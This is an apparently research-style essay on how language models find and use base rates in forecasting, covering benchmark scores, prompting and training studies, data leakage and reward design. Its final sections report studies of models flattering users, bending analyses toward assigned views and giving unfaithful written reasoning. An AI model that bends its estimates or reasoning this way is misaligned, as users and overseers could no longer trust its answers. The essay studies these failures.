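In 2025, the forecaster de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes an AI forecasting agent. When he wrote it, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament.

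### How much of the score comes from market prices?

A forecaster can do well on ForecastBench's market questions without using a reference class, because the test shows entrants the market's price, as it did the superforecasters. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous author Dominus (2026) estimates how much seeing the price helps.

ForecastBench reports its results on the Brier Index, which turns the average Brier score into a number from 0 to 100:

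Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score)

Higher is better. Perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. ForecastBench also adjusts the index for how hard each forecaster's questions were. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
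| Anyone who submitted the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, ForecastBench's own models did barely better than guessing. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had simply copied it, so they must often have moved away from it when they shouldn't have. About three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price.

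Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. The standard is demanding because the due-date price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen. Still, the result makes a high score on market questions weak evidence that a system can work out a probability from similar cases when there is no market to consult, as with the payroll user's question.

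### What a historical rate adds to a good agent

Murphy tested a forecasting agent against a baseline that used no language model. On market questions, the baseline submitted the market price. On dataset questions, it submitted the historical rate for that type of question, which is a base rate from a very broad reference class.

The agent, called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It takes up to ten steps, in which it can search the web or fetch a data series. At each step it also updates a short summary of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The final forecast combines five separate runs. Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half of each kind. Because the outcomes were already known, a filter removed search results from after the forecast date. An audit suggested that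 about 1.5% of the results the agent saw still contained later information.

The other three systems in this table were among the leaders on ForecastBench in April 2026. The scores are on the Brier Index without the adjustment for difficulty, and the overall score is the average of the other two:

| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price or historical rate | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
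| Murphy's agent | 83.8 | 62.7 | 73.3 |
| Cassi | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| Grok 4.20 (October questions only) | 79.5 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Foresight-32B (November questions only) | 81.0 | 57.6 | 69.3 |

Only Murphy's agent was significantly better overall than the baseline, which used historical rates and did no reasoning. The difference was 3.4 points. The agent's clearest advantage was on dataset questions, where its Brier score was about 0.14, compared with 0.17 for the baseline. Grok also beat the baseline on dataset questions. Its overall score wasn't significantly different from that of Murphy's agent on the questions both answered, so the ranking among the AI systems is uncertain.

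Some of the historical rates were extremely informative. ForecastBench asks whether a vaccine for a particular disease will exist by a given date, and the answer had essentially always been no. Chess players' ratings had risen by 1% or more in only about 1% of cases. If that rate holds, always answering 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.01. Other rates were nearly useless. The rate was 42% for every US economic series and 58% for every share price. Always answering with either rate has an expected score of 0.24 if the rate holds, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

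Giving the agent these rates barely changed its accuracy. Murphy attributes this to the better data the agent finds by searching. If it can see how one economic series has moved over the years, it gains little from the average of all of them. The result is evidence against supplying a broad rate to an agent that can look up a narrower one, but it doesn't show that the agent would do as well without any historical data.

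Part of the agent's advantage came from ordinary statistical programs. The language model did poorly on seasonal data, so for temperatures at French weather stations Murphy bypassed it and used a nearest-neighbor program, a few lines of code that do reference class forecasting by basing the estimate on the most similar past data. For US economic series, the agent received a simple statistical estimate along with the raw history, which Murphy thinks probably explains its lead on those questions. On share prices, every method was close to guessing.

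This fits Wang's finding that a simple count of past outcomes is a strong default. A developer who wants a model to use base rates well should probably give it a program to calculate them, and let the model decide which records to count and whether the current case is different.

### Does it help to ask for a base rate?

The simplest way to make a model use base rates is to tell it to. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this on four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 38 prompts and used each on 100 ForecastBench questions. One prompt just asked for a probability. Another told the model to begin with "the historical frequency of similar events" and then adjust for the details. A third asked how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event.

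This table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant in the main analysis after correction for the number of prompts. The first two were significant in a simpler analysis, but it did not account for the repeated use of the same questions and models. That omission can make chance differences look more reliable than they are.

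Even if the gains were real, they might have little to do with base rates. Telling the models to reason step by step, with no mention of similar cases, helped just as much as telling them to start from a base rate. Both base-rate prompts also lowered the average forecast from about 45% to 43%, which would improve the score on any set of questions where most events don't happen, whether or not the model had found a sensible rate. The models had no search results, so any base rate had to come from memory.

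Schoenegger and colleagues then tried combinations of the more promising prompts and added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No combination produced a reliable improvement. Prompts to start from a base rate and to reason step by step had each seemed to help by 0.011, but combining them changed nothing.

The harm from the Bayesian reasoning prompt is better established, because it remained significant after correction. The prompt made the models more confident but not more accurate. Their forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 under the plain prompt. Newer models still seem to have this problem, since Murphy's explicit Bayesian updating, described earlier, also did worse than a model's direct forecasts.

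Later results give little reason to expect one instruction to work for every model. Requiring the running summary raised the overall Brier Index of Murphy's agent by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Most of the improvement came on market questions. Developers should therefore test an instruction to use base rates on the model that will receive it, rather than assume from the 2024 results that it will help or that it won't.

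### Puzzles that state the base rate

Psychologists have long studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when there is evidence about a particular case. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but also gives a positive result for 10% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill will test positive, but so will 99 of the 990 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being ill, or about 8%. Many people give a much higher answer because they concentrate on the test's 90% detection rate.

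Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave 40 problems of this kind to models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jhang posed each problem with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30% to see whether the models changed their answers as much as they should. For the test just described, the correct answers are 8%, 50% and 79%. When models gave a single answer in the trial run, their errors were so small that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for these problems. Even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did well.

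A longer procedure doesn't necessarily make a probability more accurate. Asking for five estimates with weights and averaging them had a small effect, increasing the error by about 1 percentage point for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B, and slightly reducing it for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The layout of the problem can matter much more. The original problems gave their numbers in a structured form. When Jhang put similar problems into short stories, Qwen3-8B was off by 30 points on average and GPT-4o-mini by 11. These figures are rough, because there were only four stories per condition and both models are old and small. Still, people who ask an assistant for advice usually write something more like a story than a table.

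*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, to measure how far features known to bias people shifted the models' judgments. The average shifts were 3 to 8 points. Prompts that told the models to question mental shortcuts made these judgments slightly less accurate. Only one of the four types of problem in this part of the test involved base rates, so the averages may mostly reflect other biases, such as the sunk-cost fallacy.

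### Are models too optimistic?

When no base rate is available, a model has to estimate the probability from a description. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for optimism in such estimates. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as someone preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. They scored the answers like this:

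Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives 60% for success and 50% for failure, its skew is 60 − 50 = 10 points. Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen models were optimistic, with averages from 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 17 for GLM-4.7-flash, and GPT-5.4 averaged 10. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic, averaging −5 and −8 points.

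I don't think the score supports those labels. It is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so swapping success and failure wouldn't change it. A model that gives success an 80% chance and failure 20% when the two are equally likely would be very optimistic, but its skew would be zero. A positive skew means that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini overstated both success and failure.

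That is still a problem for an assistant, because the payroll user could get one answer by asking whether her project will succeed and an incompatible one by asking whether it will fail. The assistant could estimate both chances and reconcile them before it replies. In the example with 60% and 50%, averaging the two implied chances of success gives 55%. This makes the answers consistent, but both could still be wrong in the same direction.

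The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated a base rate. For instance, when told that an acceptance rate was 25%, the models repeated the figure and gave a matching probability of rejection. But their estimates changed a lot when the scenario included one sentence of favorable or unfavorable background, such as whether a founder had experience in the industry. The favorable and unfavorable versions differed by about 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet, more than the 15-point difference between the payroll user's two reference classes. The scenarios have no true answers, so we can't tell whether these adjustments were too large.

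Models also had trouble combining several pieces of evidence. When each new piece of evidence points in the same direction, the probability should keep moving that way. Five models broke this rule in 27% to 47% of the cases that Cho and Koshiyama tested.

Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes the skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 open models before and after it. All five Qwen models moved down, by 6 to 16 points, and all four Llama models moved up, by 15 to 41. Some of the Llama models often failed to give a usable answer before post-training, so the size of their change is less certain. But the opposite directions suggest that the effect depends on how the developer trains the model and isn't an inevitable result of making it helpful.

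### Finding the right rate

In a puzzle, somebody has already chosen the reference class, counted the cases and checked the count, so the model only has to use the resulting base rate. Using it is harder when the other evidence isn't numerical. In the biology test described earlier, for example, telling models to start from the correct base rate made them worse at separating true hypotheses from false ones.

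For most real questions, the model also has to find the base rate. Models had to do this in the FreeCiv simulations, where they mostly did worse than the base rate.

One run of Murphy's agent shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of class. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed that January. After its first search, the agent reasoned that attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate below 1%, and forecast 5%. It then found the president's order, learned that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised its forecast to 65%, where it stayed through several more searches. Just before submitting, it considered that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images and that such sites take one to three years to update, and it lowered its final forecast to 28%.

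WorldAtlas didn't make the change in time. Four of the five runs overlooked the fixed images, and the average of all five was 57%. In the run that noticed them, the agent used two reference classes. The first treated a renaming that a government had already ordered as if it were any other proposal. The second was much better because it concerned what would actually cause a delay. The agent's printed notes give no count of cases for either rate, so a reader can't tell whether "below 1%" and "one to three years" came from records or were just plausible figures.

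A system may also skip the search for similar cases. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the system listed a market-based tracker and Polymarket as its "outside view", which is the loose use of the term that Kokotajlo complained about. A market price isn't a record of how often the Federal Reserve cut rates in similar conditions, though it can be an excellent starting point. In the same test, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, which slightly favors the superforecasters, but one event can't show that they were right to be certain.

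The best systems on ForecastBench rely most on market prices and ready-made data series, and the payroll user's question has neither. Her assistant would have to find other companies that had tried to replace their payroll software, including those that gave up and never wrote about it. A good ForecastBench score is only indirect evidence that the assistant could do this.

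## How can a model be trained to answer this way?

Researchers have made models better forecasters by training them on good examples and by rewarding them for probabilities that fit what later happened. Both methods are meant to improve the final probability. No one seems to have published an experiment that trained a model to choose better reference classes, so a developer who wants to do that has only proposals to work from.

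### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the principles they want their models to follow. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to examine convenient conclusions at least as strictly as inconvenient ones. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. OpenAI also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

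An assistant would break Anthropic's rule about convenient conclusions if it chose a reference class because the base rate was agreeable. But neither document specifies where a model should look for similar cases, how many it needs, or what it should say when two reasonable classes have base rates of 5% and 20%.

OpenAI's ranking suits questions that already have an answer. It is harder to apply to the payroll user's question, because "a 20% chance that you give up" is neither right nor wrong, whatever her company does. If a grader marked only whether the assistant picked the right outcome, the assistant would do best by saying that the project will finish, which would be right four times out of five. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tested a reward like this, which gave credit for right answers and ignored the stated probabilities. The trained model's probabilities were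 so poor that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of 0%.

### Learning from examples

The simplest way to teach a model this habit is to show it examples. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two language models write the examples. For each question and date, they collected 16 forecasts with written reasoning, varying the news articles, the instructions and the model. The best set of instructions ended by asking the model to check its confidence and consider historical base rates. Of the 73,632 forecasts, 13,253 were more accurate than the human crowd's and met some further conditions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent of these and their reasoning, leaving out the instructions so that the model would learn to reason that way without being told.

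Keeping only forecasts that beat the crowd can select for luck rather than accuracy. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 30% chance, and the model sometimes says 20% and sometimes 40%. If the event happens, only the 40% forecasts beat the crowd, and if it doesn't, only the 20% forecasts do. Over many such events, the surviving forecasts average 26% instead of the correct 30%, even though each one seems better than the crowd's. Halawi and colleagues foresaw that this could make the model overconfident, so they discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast. In this example, that would bring the average to 28%.

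Fine-tuning improved the system's forecasts only slightly. Its Brier score was 0.186 with the original GPT-4 and 0.179 when it combined forecasts from the original and fine-tuned models, while the crowd scored 0.149. Nobody checked whether the fine-tuned model used base rates more often or chose better ones.

In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model to imitate everything a larger model wrote as it worked through the whole process, including the searches. Of their 1,338 training events from Polymarket, they used the 1,028 that fell after the smaller model's release. The larger model researched each of these events on several dates.

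Both models received the same detailed instructions, which told them to "set the outside view first" by finding the base rate for the relevant reference class, and then to move away from it only as far as the evidence justified. The instructions also told them not to calculate with invented numbers, which is good advice for an assistant working from memory. One formula in the instructions was less helpful. It gives the chance of an event in the next t years as 1 − e^(−kt/n), where k is the number of times the event has happened in n years. The result is zero for anything that has never happened, although the instructions elsewhere forbid forecasting zero for anything possible.

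On questions about 230 later events, training improved the smaller model's Brier score from 0.924 to 0.749 on the 0-to-2 scale. Most of the questions had more than two options, and spreading the probability evenly over the options would have scored 0.771. On yes-or-no questions, the trained model scored 0.539, still worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by always answering 50%. The model improved a lot from a very poor start, partly by searching more (3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4). The instruction about the outside view can't explain the improvement, because the untrained model was given it too.

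### Learning from outcomes

Imitation limits a model to roughly what its teacher can do. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, because the outcome of each event provides the feedback. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used it to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on the same 1,028 events. The training works like this:

1. The developer takes a question with a known outcome, such as which party won an election in January 2026.
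2. A program sets the date to some time before the election and lets the model search only news from before then.
3. The model researches the question and gives each party a probability. It does this 16 times, independently.
4. The program scores each forecast with a negative Brier score and deducts points for answers in the wrong format.
5. The program subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes what the model wrote in the above-average attempts more likely, and what it wrote in the others less likely.

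The program repeats this for other dates and other events. A simplified example shows what the model learns. Suppose an event has a true chance of 20%, and four attempts give it probabilities from 10% to 40%. These are their scores after the program subtracts the average, with positive numbers meaning encouragement:

| Forecast | If the event doesn't happen | If it happens | Average over many such events |
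|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 |
| 20% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 |
| 30% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 |
| 40% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 |

The correct forecast never comes first on a single event. It wins only on average, so this kind of training needs many events.

The standard version of the algorithm also divides the scores by their spread within the group, which can teach the model to be overconfident. In this example, the spread is about three times as large when the event happens, so dividing by it shrinks the penalty for having said 10%, and the 10% forecast would then earn the most on average. Ye and colleagues compared the two versions in models trained with a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The model trained with the division had a Brier score of 0.779, worse than before training, while the one trained without it scored 0.687.

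The full method, without the division and with Brier scores as the reward, improved GLM-4.5-Air's score from 0.731 to 0.626. The trained model did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, with the same tools. Training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most with early forecasts. It improved scores by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away, but by only 0.017 in the last three days.

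To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave the articles it had collected to other models, and gave the trained model articles collected by its untrained version. Better articles improved scores by 0.011 to 0.016, while better use of the same articles improved them by about 0.06. With no articles at all, the trained model scored 0.765 and the untrained one 0.801 (lower is better). Better knowledge of base rates could explain part of that gap, but so could becoming less overconfident in general, since 0.765 is barely better than the score for spreading probability evenly across the possible answers.

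Two studies from 2025 used the same approach with less searching. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 questions and gave it the evidence for each one. Its calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062. The final score averaged seven forecasts, which probably accounts for some of the gain. This table compares Brier scores across the studies:

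| Study | Training | Even guessing | Before | After | Crowd or market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Examples | 0.25 | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* | Outcomes | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| *Forecast-Dojo* | Examples | 0.771 | 0.924 | 0.749 | 0.498 |
| *ALPHABET* | Outcomes | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.498 |

The last two rows use the same test events but different models, so they don't show that training on outcomes works better than training on examples. Every trained model still did much worse than the crowd or market. All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the same training might improve a stronger model less.

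The other 2025 study, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning*, dealt with the shortage of questions. A program used news articles to write about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The questions had no list of options, so the model had to propose an answer and give its probability. The researchers preferred these open questions because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time with bad reasoning, which training then reinforces. But training on open questions alone didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so the researchers trained the final model on both.

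### Keeping the outcome out of the evidence

All this training uses past events, so the model must not see how they turned out. If it can find the outcomes by searching, it learns to look them up, which won't help the payroll user.

A model that researches past questions online can easily find the answers. In Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, a model used an ordinary search engine, and only 7% of a sample of 200 research records were free of later information. When the researchers blocked pages dated later than three days before the event, 88.5% were clean. The model's accuracy dropped by roughly 5% to 25%, depending on the type of question, which suggests how much it had relied on reading the answers. Its searches also covered a longer stretch of history. This is encouraging if the goal is for a model to look at past cases, though searching across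 many years doesn't necessarily mean searching for similar events.

Restricting a search by date doesn't fully keep out later information. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, probably because the pandemic had changed how the search engine ranked pages. Questions can also contain their own answers. Over 40% of the selected questions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* did before the researchers cleaned them, and training on the uncleaned set made the model worse at forecasting.

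Choosing questions because their outcomes are already known can also teach a model false base rates. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. In a collection of questions that had resolved by 2024, this question can appear only if the answer is yes. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, and each event has a 3% chance per year. About 26 of the events will happen within the ten years. But after one year only about three questions will have resolved, all with "yes", and a model trained on those three would learn that such events always happen. The developer should use only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of collection.

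News has a similar bias, because reporters write about companies that collapse and seldom about those that survive. A model trained on questions based on news may therefore overestimate how often such events happen. Adding questions about events that didn't happen helps, but someone has to decide how many to add, and that decision sets the base rate the model learns.

Market prices are a different kind of shortcut, because a model that can see the price may learn to copy it. Most systems on ForecastBench could have copied the market price without losing accuracy. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) hid market prices during training, so that the model could earn its reward only through its own research and prior knowledge. This seems sensible for an assistant, since most of its users' questions have no market.

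A developer could avoid leaks altogether by training on events that haven't happened yet, but would then have to wait for each outcome.

### What the reward teaches

In these experiments, the reward depends on the final probabilities and the format of the answer. Suppose the payroll user's project has a 20% chance of failing. In one attempt, the model finds 25 similar companies, of which 20% gave up, and answers 20%. In another, it starts from a 50% failure rate for "big IT projects", subtracts 30 percentage points because the supplier seems competent, and also answers 20%. Both attempts earn the same reward, whether or not the project fails. Because training changes how likely the model is to repeat everything it wrote in an attempt, it encourages the poor reference class and the arbitrary adjustment as much as the careful count.

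An improving score isn't evidence that a model's reference classes are improving, because a model can have a fair sense of the probability before it writes anything. In that case, its written reference class makes no difference to the reward. In the biology experiment described earlier, the model that stated a probability without reasoning did slightly better than the one that reasoned first. The usual argument that a bad method will fail sooner or later is probably right when the model has no other way to reach a good number. Subtracting 30 points works for this user but won't work for the next one, whose project differs in other ways, so a model that chooses good classes should get more reward over thousands of questions.

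Even a real difference between two classes takes many questions to detect. Suppose one class leads to a forecast of 20%, which is correct, and another leads to 30%. The first scores better by 0.01 on average, but on any one question the difference is either 0.05 in its favor or 0.15 against it. The average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 256 independent questions. *ALPHABET* used 3,965 combinations of event and date, but these share only 1,028 outcomes and cover topics from sport to elections, so few of them would have involved the same choice between two classes.

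### Rewarding the choice of class

None of the studies above tested the rewards proposed below, which all require the assistant to write down its reference class and base rate separately from its final forecast. The version of Murphy's forecasting agent in *ALPHABET* does something similar by keeping a "base-rate anchor" alongside its current probabilities. With an untrained GLM-4.5-Air, it scored 0.671, a gain more than half as large as the one from training. It also averaged four runs, so the anchor may account for little of that gain.

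Rewarding the base rate with its own Brier score, calculated from the outcome of the user's case, would soon teach the model to report its final forecast twice and call one of them a base rate. This is because a proper scoring rule gives the highest expected reward to the model's best estimate of that particular outcome, which is its final forecast.

A better test would use other cases. The assistant defines a class, such as prime ministers of minority coalitions within six months of an official inquiry, and states a rate. A program then applies the definition to past cases that the assistant hasn't seen, and scores the stated rate on those. Say the true rate in this class is 30%:

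| Rate the assistant states | Where it comes from | Expected Brier score on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | All prime ministers | 0.2325 |
| 50% | The 12 similar cases alone | 0.2500 |
| 28% | The 12 cases, shrunk towards the rest | 0.2104 |

This reward would penalize classes that are too broad, unadjusted rates from small classes, and rates that the assistant made up. It would also reward shrinkage without anyone having to explain it. The program should score a whole set of questions together, so that the assistant can't do well by defining easy classes in which the event almost never happens. It should also allow only facts that were available at the time, so that the assistant can't define a class with hindsight.

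The difficulty is finding the data. A developer could assemble records for heads of government, armed conflicts and building projects, but not for most of the things people ask about. The developer would hope that a model trained on subjects with good records would choose more sensible reference classes on other subjects too, but nobody knows whether it would.

Where there are no such records, a developer could at least separate the credit for the class from the credit for the adjustment. Instead of making 16 independent attempts, the model would propose four classes for each question and make four forecasts from each. The average score of a class's four forecasts would determine the reward for choosing it, and the differences among those four scores would determine the reward for the adjustments. A class that leads to a good forecast only after a lucky adjustment would then earn less than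 one that usually leads to good forecasts. Outcomes would be just as noisy, so training would still need a great many questions.

A grader could also read the model's reasoning and reward a sensible reference class. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a UniPat AI system that uses such a rubric, but argues that this rewards the real goal only indirectly. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers working alone wrote more when researchers judged their reasoning but forecast no better, which gives the objection some support. A rubric could still help reject examples with obviously bad classes before training. To produce the examples, a developer might use one of Schoenegger and colleagues' prompts, which asks the model to list several reference classes before considering the details of the case and to weight each by how informative it is. The prompt alone did little for accuracy, but it makes the model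 write out its classes, so a program or a person can check them.

A developer can use the interval score as the reward for questions about quantities. This may be the easiest proposal to try because it needs only a finished project and its duration. A duration also carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome.

The assistant still has to learn when to give a single number, a range, scenarios or an admission that there is no useful record. A developer could let a simulated user act on the answer and reward the assistant according to the result. In the license extension example, an answer that mentioned both failure rates would earn more than "12.5%" alone, because the payroll user could save money by finding out which rate applied. But a simulated user may read every qualification and do the arithmetic correctly, so this reward could produce answers that are too long and technical for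 real people. The developer would have to test the format on real people too.

### Side effects

A model trained on the Brier score alone may learn to avoid guessing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning*, one such model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Under that reward, "Unknown" at 0% scores nothing, and a guess with a 5% chance of being right, honestly labeled 5%, scores only 0.0025 on average, so the model gains little by looking for a good guess. Adding a full point for a correct answer raised the average reward for the same guess to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly.

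The equivalent for an assistant would be to recite the base rate and ignore the user's details. That is sometimes right, but a model that learns to do it on hard questions may keep doing it when the details are decisive. If the payroll user mentions that her supplier has just gone bankrupt, "about 20% of such projects fail" is a bad answer. The training in *ALPHABET* doesn't seem to have had this effect, because the trained model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. A developer can check for this habit by changing one important detail in a question and seeing whether the forecast changes.

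In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) describe a similar habit in DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model they hadn't trained. When asked about future events, it often put probability on answers such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. The questions came from news articles, so something had usually happened. The model may have used a base rate that was reasonable for events in general but too favorable to "no change" for this test. Training it to score better on such questions could make it worse at answering users, who also ask about things that never make the news.

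Training can also stop the assistant from saying that the evidence doesn't settle a question, which is sometimes the right answer. *Forecast-Dojo* and *ALPHABET* both include the instruction "'Uncertain' is not an answer", and *ALPHABET* gives the worst possible score to a response without usable probabilities. These rules make sense in a forecasting contest. But the historical record is consistent with very different risks of nuclear war this century, so the same rules would train the assistant to give a user who asks about that risk a precise number that the evidence doesn't support. The training set should include questions like this one and reward the assistant for explaining why the record doesn't settle them.

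The training data should also include ordinary questions. A user who asks whether her new payroll software can export a spreadsheet wants a yes or a no, and one who asks which of two deadlines comes first doesn't need to hear how often companies miss deadlines. An assistant trained on forecasts might offer base rates in both cases. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning*, forecasting training improved the model's calibration on tests of factual knowledge and science, which is some evidence that its effects spread beyond forecasts. A habit of reciting statistics could spread in the same way. Including ordinary questions, and marking down answers that add an unnecessary base rate, would be an easy precaution.

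## How can one check that a model chose its reference class sensibly?

In an invented example, a user asks an assistant whether the competition regulator will block a merger between two supermarket chains. She works for a rival chain and mentions that she hopes it will. The assistant replies that the regulator blocked 34% of past mergers between chains with many overlapping stores, and forecasts 34%. The user can't tell from this answer whether the assistant chose that reference class because it was sensible or because its base rate suited her.

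Waiting for the outcome won't help much. Suppose the true chance is 15%, and the assistant gives 34% to users who hope for a block and 6% to users who hope for approval. If users are evenly split, its expected Brier score is 0.150, compared with 0.128 for a forecaster who always gives 15%. On questions like this one, it would take about 94 outcomes for that gap to reach twice its standard error. The developer would also need a forecaster with the correct probabilities for comparison. Even then, the developer wouldn't know that users' hopes were the reason for the poor forecasts.

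### How a convenient class arises

A model can settle on an answer and then look for cases that fit it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post hoc reasoning, in which the written steps justify "a predetermined answer". That answer may come from the model's own first impression or from the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which statements like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Forecasts may be even more vulnerable than factual questions like these, because models may be easier to sway when they are unsure. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) suggests this, since models in that study gave in more often when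 their original answer had been wrong. Written reasoning made them give in less often, but it could also hide the fact that they had given in.

Users may encourage the problem by checking only the answers that surprise them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that when users do this, an AI that benefits from looking reliable does best by tilting its answers toward what they expect. A developer's graders could have the same effect if they questioned a base rate of 6% but accepted one of 34%.

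The experiment closest to choosing a reference class had AI agents choose a statistical analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents survey data and asked how immigration affects support for the welfare state. They assigned some agents pro-immigration views and others anti-immigration views, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and reported one. On average, the two groups reported opposite effects, and the gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Opposing beliefs also led agents to different conclusions on coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

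Reviewers found little wrong with most of these analyses. Another AI passed 86% of the 160 reports. Three human experts each read a sample of 40, and 78% of those reports got a pass from at least two of them.

In the first round, the two groups' results were nearly identical. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it grew again when they picked one analysis to report. When a simple analysis showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent accepted it, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and planned a further adjustment. An assistant could arrive at a convenient reference class in the same way if it only questions whether past mergers are comparable when their base rate is unwelcome.

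*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with newer models and the same immigration question. Giving agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. An explicit request for supporting results, however, raised the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had mostly left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict.

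The difference may be because Miao and colleagues' agents had to pick one result out of 100, while these agents reported many. If so, asking an assistant to list several classes with their rates would give it less room to pick a convenient one. It could still decide which class to emphasize after seeing the rates.

### Why reading the reasoning isn't enough

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models comparison questions with the names in both orders. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It said no, because the river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere. With the names swapped, the correct answer was yes, but the model said no again in 63% of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has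 little meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem reasonable on its own, but comparing them shows that the model didn't apply the same standard to both questions.

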